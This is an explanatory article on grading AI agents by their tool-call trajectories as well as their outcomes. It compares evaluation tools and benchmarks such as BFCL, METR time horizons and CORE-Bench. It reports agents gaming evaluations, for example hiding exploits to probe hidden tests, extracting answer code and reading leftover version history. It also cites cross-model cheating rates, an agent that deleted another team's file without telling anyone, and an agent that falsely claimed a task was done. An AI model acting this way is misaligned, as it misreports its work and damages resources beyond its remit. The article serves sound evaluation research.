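# Grading the steps an AI agent takes, not only its result

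## What a grader can see in an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in a series of steps, with little or no human help. Companies use agents for many purposes, including answering customers and writing code. Developers and outside evaluators test an agent by giving it tasks in a controlled environment and scoring what it does in each run. The grader that assigns the score can be code, another model, or a person.

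A grader can judge an agent's result or the steps the agent took to reach it. The two judgments often agree. When they disagree, either can be wrong, and working out which takes some care.

### The loop and the record it leaves

An agent works in a loop. The model starts with a request and a list of functions it may use. It then writes either a message or a tool call, which is a request to run one named function with given arguments. Ordinary software around the model, known as a harness or scaffold, runs the function and returns the result. The model reads the result and makes its next call, repeating this until it stops or hits a limit. Each step builds on the ones before, so errors can spread through a run and pile up, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

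After a run, a grader can examine three things. The first is the final message, in which the agent tells the user what happened. The second is the outcome, or the state of the environment at the end, such as the contents of a database. The third is the trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls, arguments and tool results, plus the model's reasoning if the harness logs it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

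The final message is the weakest evidence because the agent writes it. The outcome is harder to fake but doesn't show how the agent reached it. The trajectory contains the most information, but it is long, and there is no obvious rule for turning it into a score.

### One refund, two runs

For example, a customer asks an online shop to refund a $60 pair of headphones. The shop's support agent has five functions. The shop's rules require it to use all five before closing the case and to check eligibility before making any payment.

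| Tool call | What it does | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| verify_customer | Confirms that the person writing owns the account | Read |
| lookup_order | Fetches the item, price and date | Read |
| get_policy | Fetches the refund rules | Read |
| check_eligibility | Tests this order against the rules and against earlier refunds | Read |
| issue_refund | Pays the money and records the payment | Write |

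A read action only fetches information. A write action changes the environment, and here there is just one.

In the first run, the agent makes all five calls. The eligibility check shows that the order qualifies, so the agent refunds $60 and tells the customer that the money is on its way. In the second run, the agent goes straight from get_policy to issue_refund, skipping the eligibility check. The order happened to be eligible, so the right customer still gets the right amount. The final database is the same in both runs, and the replies can be identical. A grader that reads the reply gives both runs full marks, as does one that compares the final database with a correct one, the method used in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The runs differ only in their trajectories, since the second has four calls instead of five. The second run is a corrupt success, meaning that it reaches the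 correct outcome but breaks a rule about how to reach it.

Even if this refund did no harm, the agent paid without knowing whether it should, and it would pay twice if a customer had already been refunded. A test that grades only outcomes can detect this problem if its designers include an order that fails the check, because the correct database for that order has no second refund. Anthropic's guide similarly recommends test sets that cover both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it should not.

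That remedy does not work for rules about read actions. Suppose the agent opens another customer's order while looking for the right one. This breaks a privacy rule but changes nothing in the database, so no choice of test customer will make the breach show up there, and the grader has to look at the agent's calls to find it.

### Reasons to read the steps

Rules of procedure are therefore the clearest reason to grade steps. Anthropic's guide outlines a grader for a refund much like this one. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks for three required calls, which verify the customer's identity, pay no more than $100 and send a confirmation, and caps the conversation at ten turns. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade the run, then assesses the agent's empathy and whether it based its answer on the policy it had fetched. The outline is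 meant to show the available parts, and Anthropic does not suggest that every test needs them all. The required calls do not include an eligibility check, so that list would not catch the shortcut in the second run. Grading steps catches an omission only if someone listed the step in advance or a judge happens to notice that it is missing.

An agent's steps can also show why a run failed. A failed refund looks the same in the database whether the agent could not find the order, misread the policy or ran out of turns. The agent is not always at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had been rejecting "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly.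 With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic advises reading the trajectories of failed runs, since they show whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

A grader that sees the steps can also give partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but then fails to issue the refund, is better than one that fails at the start. A grader that checks only the database scores them equally.

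The choice between grading steps and grading results emerged from research on mathematical reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that feedback on answers alone gave nearly the same rate of wrong answers as training on human-written solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). But models trained directly on answer correctness had faulty reasoning behind at least 12.4% of their correct answers, against 3.8% for the best method with feedback on steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested harder problems, using 800,000 human labels on single steps to train a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions. The model picked a correct solution for 78% of test problems and clearly beat a model trained on answers, partly because a step label also shows where the mistake is.

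Later work has narrowed the gap. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model using only labels on final results. The model finds faulty steps in mathematical solutions better than some much larger specialist models. The paper notes that in mathematics correct steps largely determine the final result. This does not hold in the refund case, where a missing step does not change the result, so it seems unwise to apply the finding to agents without a separate test.

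### When the path decides what the result means

The last reason is cheating, since an agent that can run commands and open files can also look for the answer key. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts at the same task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool that searches its old trajectories for cheating. Its parent agency, NIST, published the findings, which include a category called "solution contamination," where the agent solves a task with information that it was not supposed to have and would not have in the real setting. The general term is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grading rule without doing what the rule was meant to measure.

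METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed how much can depend on this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before the model's release. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which an agent has a 50% predicted chance of success. The hours indicate the task's difficulty, and an agent may finish much faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts six runs on each task, fits a curve that relates success to human working time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Every run must therefore be scored as a success or a failure, and when a suite has few very long tasks, the scores on those tasks strongly affect the result.

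METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had run on the same harness. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

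METR usually marks such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The three estimates differ only in how the evaluators scored those runs, since the agent's behavior was the same in each.

Each of the three treatments has a drawback. Marking the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the figures as robust, and it warns on its own page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. It relied on other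 benchmark scores from OpenAI, and on the long-run trend, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. In November 2026 METR released updated measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. Longer tasks help with the 16-hour ceiling but do not settle how to count a run that cheated.

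Even the lowest estimate depends on someone reading the trajectories. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, then several human reviewers examine the flagged runs and decide the scores. An undetected cheat counts as a success. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and LLM judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating, and instead plants exploits in the tasks that software can automatically detect an agent using. This method reliably counts uses of the planted exploits, but an agent may also find exploits that nobody planted.

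Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further rates from the same test, with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the models that cheat least mean little, unlike the large gap between them and the models that cheat most. If a model cheats in half its runs, a success rate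 that ignores the steps it took is a very poor measure of what it can do.

These rates can't be compared directly with METR's findings, because Gray Swan uses its own scenarios and a broader definition of cheating. In one of its cases, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A grader that measured only disk space would have passed the run, but one that also checked the other team's files would have caught the damage from the outcome alone. How much a grader needs the trajectory therefore depends partly on how much of the environment it checks.

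### Many paths can be right

With all that in favor of reading the steps, Anthropic's guide still advises against the most obvious way of grading them. Checking that an agent made particular calls in a particular order is, in its engineers' experience, "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not think of. They suggest that it is often better to grade what the agent produced. Their guide also describes how Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution the better one for the user. (The airline might see it differently.)

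In the refund example, one agent fetches the policy before it looks up the order, and another mistypes the order number and has to call lookup_order twice. Both verify the customer and check eligibility before they pay, but a grader that required the five calls exactly as listed would fail them. Each failure would be a false alarm, a correct run marked as faulty. A grader that ignored the sequence of calls would pass an agent that made all five but called issue_refund before check_eligibility, paying the customer before it knew whether they were entitled to the money.

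## Matching a reference path in commercial and open-source evaluation tools

Despite Anthropic's advice, many tools for testing agents can compare a run with a reference trajectory, a correct sequence of tool calls that someone writes in advance. Code does the comparison, which takes little compute and always gives the same answer for the same run. What the comparison measures depends mainly on whether the order of the calls matters and whether the agent may make extra ones.

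### Five ways to compare two lists of calls

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation for the company's evaluation service, defines five metrics that compare a run with a reference.

| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the agent made the reference calls in the reference order and no others, otherwise 0 |
| In-order match | 1 if the run contains every reference call in the reference order, with extra calls allowed, otherwise 0 |
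| Any-order match | 1 if the run contains every reference call in any order, with extra calls allowed, otherwise 0 |
| Precision | The share of the agent's calls that also appear in the reference |
| Recall | The share of the reference calls that the agent made |

Extra calls lower precision and missing calls lower recall, while order affects neither. The F1 score, a common way to combine the two, equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. Google's five metrics do not include F1, but Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, which documents an open-source Python library, defines an F1 score for trajectories.

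### Scoring the refund

In the refund example, the reference trajectory is verify_customer, lookup_order, get_policy, check_eligibility, issue_refund. Suppose the agent has a sixth function, get_shipping, a read action that fetches the delivery status.

Run A follows the reference exactly. Run B fetches the policy before it looks up the order and makes an extra, harmless call to get_shipping. Run C skips check_eligibility and pays anyway. Run D makes all five calls but pays before it checks eligibility. The order happens to be eligible, so all four runs leave the database in the same state.

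| Metric | Run A: follows the reference | Run B: harmless detour | Run C: no eligibility check | Run D: pays, then checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1 |

Exact match and in-order match both fail Run B, along with Runs C and D, which broke the shop's rules. Run B fails in-order match only because it swapped two read actions whose order makes no difference. Any-order match correctly passes B and fails C, but it wrongly passes D.

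F1 does worse. It scores Run B's harmless detour only 0.02 above Run C's dangerous omission, and it gives Run D a perfect score. The gap between B and C shrinks as tasks get longer. With n calls in the reference, a run with one extra call has an F1 of 2n/(2n+1), and a run with one missing call has an F1 of 2(n−1)/(2n−1). The difference is 2/(4n²−1), which is 0.02 for five calls and about 0.001 for twenty. If Run B had made a second harmless lookup, its F1 would have dropped to 0.83, below Run C's.

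Reporting precision and recall separately helps a little, since Run B has a recall of 1 and Run C only 0.8. When Google Cloud launched these metrics, it said that an agent with high recall is unlikely to miss crucial steps. But recall gives every step the same weight, so an agent that skips the one safety check in a twenty-step task still has a recall of 0.95.

Pydantic's default setting ranks the runs in an even less useful order. It finds the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both trajectories, ignoring any calls in between, and computes precision and recall from the length of that series. For Run B the series has four calls, because get_policy and lookup_order cannot both count. This gives a precision of 4/6, a recall of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.73. Run B thus scores lower than Run C (0.89) and Run D (0.80), although it is the only one of the three that followed the shop's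 rules.

An extra call can also do much more harm than checking the shipping record. If an agent followed the reference and then called issue_refund again, it would pass both in-order and any-order match. Pydantic also offers an F1 score that ignores order, but it would give this run 0.91, the same as Run B with its extra shipping lookup. A grader that compared the final database with a correct one would catch the double payment.

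### The same comparison under other names

Google also publishes the Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents, which offers the three all-or-nothing rules. The default is exact match, according to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*. ADK scores each invocation (one user request and the agent's response) as 1 or 0 and averages the scores over the conversation. The developer sets the lowest average that passes. Google's examples for this metric set it at 1.0, so one mismatch fails the whole conversation. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent could depart from the reference in one of five turns and still pass, even if it paid without checking in that turn.

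LangChain, whose framework is widely used to build agents, offers four modes for matching a reference path in its agentevals package. As LangChain's *Agent Evals* explains, strict mode requires the same messages and calls in the same order, though the messages' wording can differ. Unordered mode allows any order but still forbids extra calls. Superset mode requires every reference call and allows extra ones, while subset mode allows omissions but no extra calls.

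By these rules, Run B passes only in superset mode and Run C only in subset mode, while Run D passes in every mode except strict. Similar names can mean different things, since Run B passes Google's any-order match but fails LangChain's unordered match. Run C's pass in subset mode is correct, because LangChain recommends that mode for checking that an agent stayed within its expected scope, which Run C did.

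Choosing the wrong mode is easy. PyPI's *AgentEvals*, the package's page in the public library of Python software, suggests unordered mode for an agent that must look up company policy at some point before it approves spending on a pizza party. Unordered mode confirms that the lookup happened, but it would also pass an agent that approved the spending before reading the policy, which is Run D's mistake.

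Tools also need rules for handling failed calls and for deciding when two calls have the same arguments. Pydantic leaves out calls that ended in an error unless the developer chooses to include them, so a lookup that failed because of a mistyped order number would not count against the agent. When comparing arguments, agentevals requires them to be identical by default.

Two other toolkits use an LLM judge for the comparison. In the trajectory evaluator from Strands Agents, an open-source project started at Amazon Web Services, the developer writes a rubric and the judge scores the run from 0 to 1. Exact, in-order and any-order match are only helper functions the judge can call, so the rubric determines how serious each departure is. One sample rubric gives 0.5 for the right tools in the wrong order and 0 for a missing step. Another, which grades efficiency, gives 0.7 for some redundant steps.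 A judge applying the first rubric to the refund would give Run C a 0, which is a much clearer verdict than an F1 of 0.89.

Arize, which makes the open-source evaluation library Phoenix, sends the judge the user's request, the available tools and the ordered list of calls. The judge labels the whole trajectory correct or incorrect and can add an explanation. The reference trajectory is optional.

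Google has moved in the same direction. According to Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, its newer evaluation service uses a language model to write pass-or-fail tests for each case, based on the case itself, the developer's instructions to the agent and the descriptions of the agent's tools. An LLM judge then grades the run against those tests. If the shop's instructions required the agent to check eligibility before paying, the model could turn that rule into a test without anyone writing out a full path. The grade's accuracy then depends on whether the model writes the right test and the judge applies it correctly.

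### Marking some steps as mandatory

A developer can get better verdicts from plain code by deciding which steps matter. Google Cloud's documentation includes a sample metric, essential_tools_present, which takes a list of required tools and returns the share of them that the agent called. With verify_customer, check_eligibility and issue_refund on the list, Run B scores 1 and Run C scores 2/3. With only check_eligibility on the list, Run C scores 0. Because the metric is an average, each step counts for less as the list grows. A developer who considers every listed step mandatory should therefore fail any run that scores below 1.

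Strands Agents has a simpler check, ToolCalled, which looks for a call to a single tool anywhere in the run. Another check, StateEquals, compares part of the environment with an expected value. Together, they could confirm that the shop paid the refund and that the agent called check_eligibility at some point.

None of these checks depends on order, so Run D still passes. In-order match can fix that if the reference lists only the calls whose order matters. Google recommends this use in the ADK documentation when key calls must happen in sequence but the agent may do other things in between. Suppose the shop cuts its reference to verify_customer, check_eligibility, issue_refund. Run B now scores 1, because its detour falls between required calls. Runs C and D score 0, because C never checks eligibility and D checks it too late. The shop could then add an any-order match on all five calls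 to enforce its rule that the agent use each of them, while still allowing the two lookups in either order.

Shortening the reference is the only change, and the metric that couldn't separate these runs now classifies all of them correctly. The full reference recorded one good way to do the job, whereas the short one lists what the shop requires and has to be written by someone who knows the shop's rules. Even with the right list, the grader confirms only that the agent made the call, and the agent may have ignored the result.

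Maintaining a reference takes judgment too. Google's *ADK Evaluation Guide* warns that models often take actions that nobody requested, such as searching the web after saving a user's preferences, and that these actions fail exact match. It suggests a looser match type, an LLM judge with a rubric, or an instruction telling the agent to stop. It also suggests adding to the reference every tool the agent might call. But all three match types require every listed call, so an agent that sensibly skipped the search would then fail.

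The guide also lists updating the expected calls as one response to a low trajectory score. This makes sense when the reference is wrong, but updating it to match Run C would make skipping the eligibility check the expected behavior.

Some calls are never compared with the reference. The guide notes that the trajectory score is always 0 when a model runs Google search internally, and it advises removing the metric in that case.

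### Fixed sequences and required calls

Anthropic's January 2026 guide may seem inconsistent, because it calls fixed sequences too rigid but includes a sample grader for refunds that requires three tool calls. A second sample grader is for a coding agent that has to fix a login flaw involving empty passwords. It requires the agent to read a file in the authentication folder, edit a file and run the tests. It also checks the result, since two tests must pass and the security log must show a blocked login.

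However, the objection is to prescribing the whole route, which neither sample does. Each requires three calls in any order and allows others, although the refund sample limits the number of turns. In Google's terms, each is close to an any-order match against a very short reference. The agent can search the code however it likes and try several fixes, as long as it makes the required calls at some point in the run.

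Even a short list of requirements can be too rigid. If the coding agent read the relevant file with a general command-line tool instead of read_file, it would see the same code but fail the first requirement. That requirement is hard to justify if the aim is only to fix the flaw. Requiring a test run is easier to justify, since a team may reasonably want its agents to test every change, even those that turn out to be correct.

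Anthropic's guide also advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, so that an agent does not fail because of an ambiguous specification. By this standard, a grader can fairly require the eligibility check if the shop gives its rules to the agent. It would be unfair to require the agent to look up the order before the policy, because nobody asked for that sequence and the reference just happens to list the calls that way.

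In September 2026, two Google engineers made a similar distinction in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026). They recommend strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution, such as confirming that a coding agent ran the tests. For more complex tasks, they advise against requiring a rigid tool sequence because the model may take an unexpected but correct path. They prefer a looser check, such as an LLM judge that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem successfully and safely. Their sample test asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View and fails it if it never calls web search. The agent may make any number of other calls before or after.

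The search requirement makes sense because a model's training data can't include today's weather. An answer given without a search could be right only by luck, as Run C's refund was.

The purpose of the test also matters. Google's ADK documentation recommends trajectory matching for regression testing, where developers check that a change to an agent has not altered behavior that used to work. If the agent starts making its calls in a new order, the developer may want to know even when the new order is fine, and can quickly review and accept it. In a benchmark that compares models, the same mismatch lowers the agent's score, and often nobody reviews it. Mullen and Gunderman add that models vary from run to run, so they would track pass rates over batches instead of blocking a software change whenever one run fails.

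Exact match therefore suits only the few cases where the procedure is fixed or any change is worth reviewing. For most other tasks, both companies' advice points to requiring a few steps and checking the result.

### Graders of results need correcting too

Grading only the result would avoid the problem of unexpected paths if result graders were reliable, but often they are not. Anthropic's guide describes a Terminal-Bench task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked one particular location. It also reports that some tasks in METR's time horizon benchmark told agents to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

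In the best-known case, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after corrections, but about two thirds of that gain came from changing the harness, not the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the benchmark's developers first ran the model in their own harness, which they used for every model to keep comparisons fair. Switching to the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score to 78% with the grading unchanged. Correcting the grading then raised it to 95%.

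Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% with Claude Code, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the original harness. The developers were unsure why, but one of their guesses was that the detailed instructions in their harness had helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

The remaining 17 points count against outcome graders. To allow for small variations, the developers had run every task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval based on those runs. When a task gave the same number each time, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only in the last decimal places. This fault and the ambiguous task descriptions affected eight tasks. The developers checked Opus 4.5's work on them by hand and marked all eight correct. They removed a ninth because it needed a dataset no longer online. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench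 Hard*, still ranks the run by its automatic score of 77.78% and shows the manually validated 95.5% beside it.

Some of these rejections did depend on the agent's path. The developers found that Opus 4.5 often used a correct technique slightly different from the one they had expected, and the automatic grader marked the result wrong. The grader checked only the result, but its range of acceptable answers was based on a particular technique.

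These errors were hard to see when the best agents scored around 20%, because few runs got far enough to expose them. As agents improve, they solve more tasks and find more routes that the designers did not foresee, so an old answer key can become less accurate. A reference trajectory can become less accurate in the same way, and it can also reject an unexpected route even when the final answer matches exactly.

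## Checking tool arguments: the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard

An agent can make every call in the reference, in the right order, and still refund the wrong customer. If it calls issue_refund for order 1024 when the customer wrote about order 1042, the mistake is in the argument. Checking arguments requires deciding which values count as correct, and there is often more than one.

The best-known test of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public ranking of models by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) grade single calls by comparing their structure with an answer key, so that they can cover thousands of functions without running every one.

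### One call through the checker

BFCL's checker parses the text of a model's function call into an abstract syntax tree, the branching structure that an interpreter builds from code before running it. The tree separates the function's name from the name and value of each argument, so spacing and the order of named arguments make no difference. The answer key lists the accepted values for each argument.

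Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, discuss a test item in which a user asks for the humidity in Miami, Florida, over the next seven days. Suppose a model answers by calling weather.humidity_forecast with the location "Miami, FL" and the number of days set to 7. The checker goes through four steps:

1. **Function name.** The model has to call weather.humidity_forecast, and it does.
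2. **Parameters.** The call has to include every required parameter and none that the function lacks. It passes.
3. **Types.** The location has to be text and the number of days a whole number. The call passes, but it would fail if the model had written the 7 as text, in quotation marks.
4. **Values.** Each value has to match an entry on its list. The 7 matches. The accepted locations are "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", so "Miami, FL" does not.

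The whole call fails. The checker ignores capitalization, spaces and some punctuation when it compares text, so "miami,florida" would pass, but this does not help with an abbreviation. The list also accepts "FL" alone, which is a worse value than the rejected one because it names a state and no city.

*Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing which model should handle a tool call, gives more examples of correct calls that the checker marked wrong, along with fixes.

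### Rephrased requests

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor of IBM Research found the Miami problem while testing whether models still make the right call when a user words a request differently. They took 200 single-turn BFCL items and had a language model rephrase each request without changing its meaning. One of them read 50 of the new versions and found no change in meaning.

All nine models scored lower on the rephrased requests. The relative drop ranged from 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.915 to 0.845) to 19% for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B (0.945 to 0.770). But many of the rephrased requests changed the form of a name, such as "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL", and the grader rejected the models' answers when they copied the new form because it was not on the list of accepted values. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched values. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures to the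 grader.

By a rough calculation, the grader could account for nearly all of the drop. Llama 3.1 70B was marked wrong on 7 of the 200 original requests and 35 of the rephrased ones. If 70% to 90% of those 35 were marked wrong only because a good value was missing from the list, between 4 and 10 real errors remain, which is close to the original 7. This is the most favorable reading for the models because it treats every mismatched value as good, and some were probably wrong. The paper did not regrade the calls with a better checker, so the exact split is unknown.

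In a second experiment with the same grader, the researchers kept the original requests but added related functions, raising the average number available from 2.7 to 5.6. Scores fell by 1% to 8%, and this time the models had made real mistakes. One agent, asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, requested the whole league table although another function would have returned the club's position. The models date from 2024 and are long out of date, but the gaps in the answer key do not depend on which model is tested.

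### Which arguments need an exact match

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing values by meaning. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, does this for BFCL's longer tasks with an LLM judge instructed to look for parameters "semantically equivalent" to the expected ones. Both approaches should accept "Miami, FL", but they are not good for checking order numbers, since 1042 and 1024 look similar but belong to different customers.

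A developer can instead set the rule for each tool. LangChain's agentevals package requires identical arguments by default, but it also has three looser modes. Ignore mode accepts any arguments as long as the agent called the right tool. Subset mode accepts a call if all its arguments appear in the reference call, so the agent may leave some out. Superset mode accepts a call that contains all the reference arguments, so the agent may add others. Developers can also list the fields that must match for a given tool, or write their own comparison function.

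Suppose the reference call to issue_refund has the order number 1042, the amount $60 and the note "Faulty headphones". The custom rule in the last column requires the order number and amount to match exactly and ignores everything else.

| The agent's call | Exact | Ignore | Subset | Superset | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the note | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Leaves out the note | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
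| Also asks for an emailed receipt | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds $600 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Leaves out the amount | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Only the custom rule accepts the three harmless changes and rejects the two errors in the amount. Writing it required knowing what each field does. The rule ignores the extra argument, and would have done so even if that argument had switched off the shop's refund limit.

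Identifiers, amounts of money, email addresses and account numbers need an exact match, because a small difference means the wrong amount or the wrong target. Dates and phone numbers also have one correct value but can be written in several ways, so code can convert them to a standard form before comparing them. Free text, such as a note or the body of a message, rarely needs to match word for word. An LLM judge can instead check what it says, for example whether a message promises the customer $600. Gaia2, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, checks some arguments by exact match and others with an LLM judge.

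### Comparing what the calls did

Another option is to run the calls and compare their effects. If a weather service returns the same forecast for "Miami" and "Miami, FL", the difference in spelling does not matter. BFCL adopted this approach for longer tasks in version 3, released in September 2024 by Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard. Version 3 added conversations in which a user makes several requests in a simulated environment, such as a file system or a travel-booking service. Different sequences of calls can often satisfy such requests, so a list of accepted calls would be too rigid.

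*CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) describes the rule in detail, based on the checker's code as released in March 2026. There are 200 conversations across eight simulated services, each in four variants, which makes 800 test items. The checker keeps two copies of each service. It runs the model's calls in one copy and the reference calls in the other, and makes two comparisons after each turn:

- **State.** Every public attribute (a value that the service stores, such as a list of bookings) has to be the same in both copies. The checker skips private attributes, which have names starting with an underscore.
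- **Results.** Everything that the reference calls returned in that turn has to appear among the results the model has received so far. The order doesn't matter and extra results are allowed, but if the reference calls returned the same result twice, the model must have received it twice.

The comparison of results covers read actions. Without it, a model asked to look something up could do nothing and still pass. An item passes only if every turn passes both comparisons, so a model that corrects an early mistake in a later turn still fails.

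In the refund example, this rule would pass both the agent that made a harmless extra lookup and an agent that opened another customer's order, since extra results are allowed. It would fail the agent that skipped check_eligibility, because that result would be missing. It would also fail the agent that paid twice, because the database would differ. It would usually pass an agent that paid first and checked afterwards, provided the check returned the same result after the payment.

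Comparing results also brings back some of the rigidity of a reference path. An agent fails if it skips a lookup that the reference includes but the task does not need. It also fails if it gets a fact from a different function than the reference uses and that function returns the fact in a different format.

The state comparison can also miss mistakes. *CAREFUL-Bench* points out that the file system stores its current folder as a private attribute, so the comparison doesn't catch a move to the wrong folder unless a later call exposes it.

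A larger problem is that a model fails an item if it asks a question in a turn where the reference calls a function. BFCL's developers wrote the user's messages in advance, so the simulated user never answers the model. *CAREFUL-Bench* counts 342 destructive calls among the 1,142 reference calls in the basic set, and a model gets no credit for asking permission before making one of them.

Two of the four variants withhold a function or a necessary value for one turn, which gives the model a reason to ask for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) reports that BFCL does not score that turn, so a model gains nothing by asking. A model that guesses the missing value loses only if the guess leaves the wrong state behind. BFCL once had a check for this turn, but its developers removed it after eight days and chose instead to test whether the model acts correctly once it has the information.

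The current version, V4, keeps these multi-turn tasks and adds agentic tasks that test web search and memory. According to the documentation of EvalScope, an open-source evaluation framework, the agentic tasks make up 40% of the overall score, the multi-turn tasks 30%, and recognizing when no function fits 10%. The single calls that the syntax-tree checker was built for make up the remaining 20%.

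### Whether each call could have run

BFCL's multi-turn rule ignores failed calls that have no lasting effect. *Prefix Executability*, by Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues at Oracle (2026), counts them by checking whether the environment could have carried out each call when the agent made it. A syntax-tree check can confirm that a customer number is text, but not that the customer exists.

Their checker replays a run from its initial state. For each call, it checks that the tool is available, the arguments fit the tool's description, any value the call refers to exists by then, and the tool's preconditions hold. It then runs the call and stops at the first one that fails. It uses no reference path or LLM judge. A run with T calls whose first invalid call is number F scores (F − 1)/T, so a ten-call run that first goes wrong at the eighth call scores 0.7. A run with no invalid call scores 1.

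In one example, an agent has to delete a contact. It first passes the contact's phone number where the tool requires a stored identifier, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then searches for the contact by phone number, finds the identifier and deletes the contact. The agent completes the task, but the run scores 0 because its first call was invalid.

Such recoveries can be very common. In one test on 200 BFCL tasks, Llama 4 Maverick wrote a plan and then followed it without first checking it. The agent succeeded on 148 tasks but made an invalid call in 138 of them. With GPT-5.4, the same design succeeded on 94% of tasks, but only 47% of its runs had no invalid calls. When a language model checked the plan before the agent acted, the success rate stayed at 94% and the share of runs with no invalid calls rose to 94%.

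These figures depend heavily on the agent's design. When GPT-5.4 worked step by step without a plan, none of the 61 runs that included an invalid step succeeded. Checking the plan did not consistently help on the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan written in advance may go out of date as the user replies.

How much an invalid call matters depends on the tool. The rejected deletion changed nothing and added one step, so failing the whole run for it would be harsh. Guessing an identifier this way is much more worrying if the guess might match someone else's record, because the call would then run and the checker would count it as valid. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that an executable run can still be wrong or unsafe.

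### Valid calls, wrong records

Microsoft built its ThinkingBox benchmark around failures that look like successes. In an example from *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and tells the guest it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

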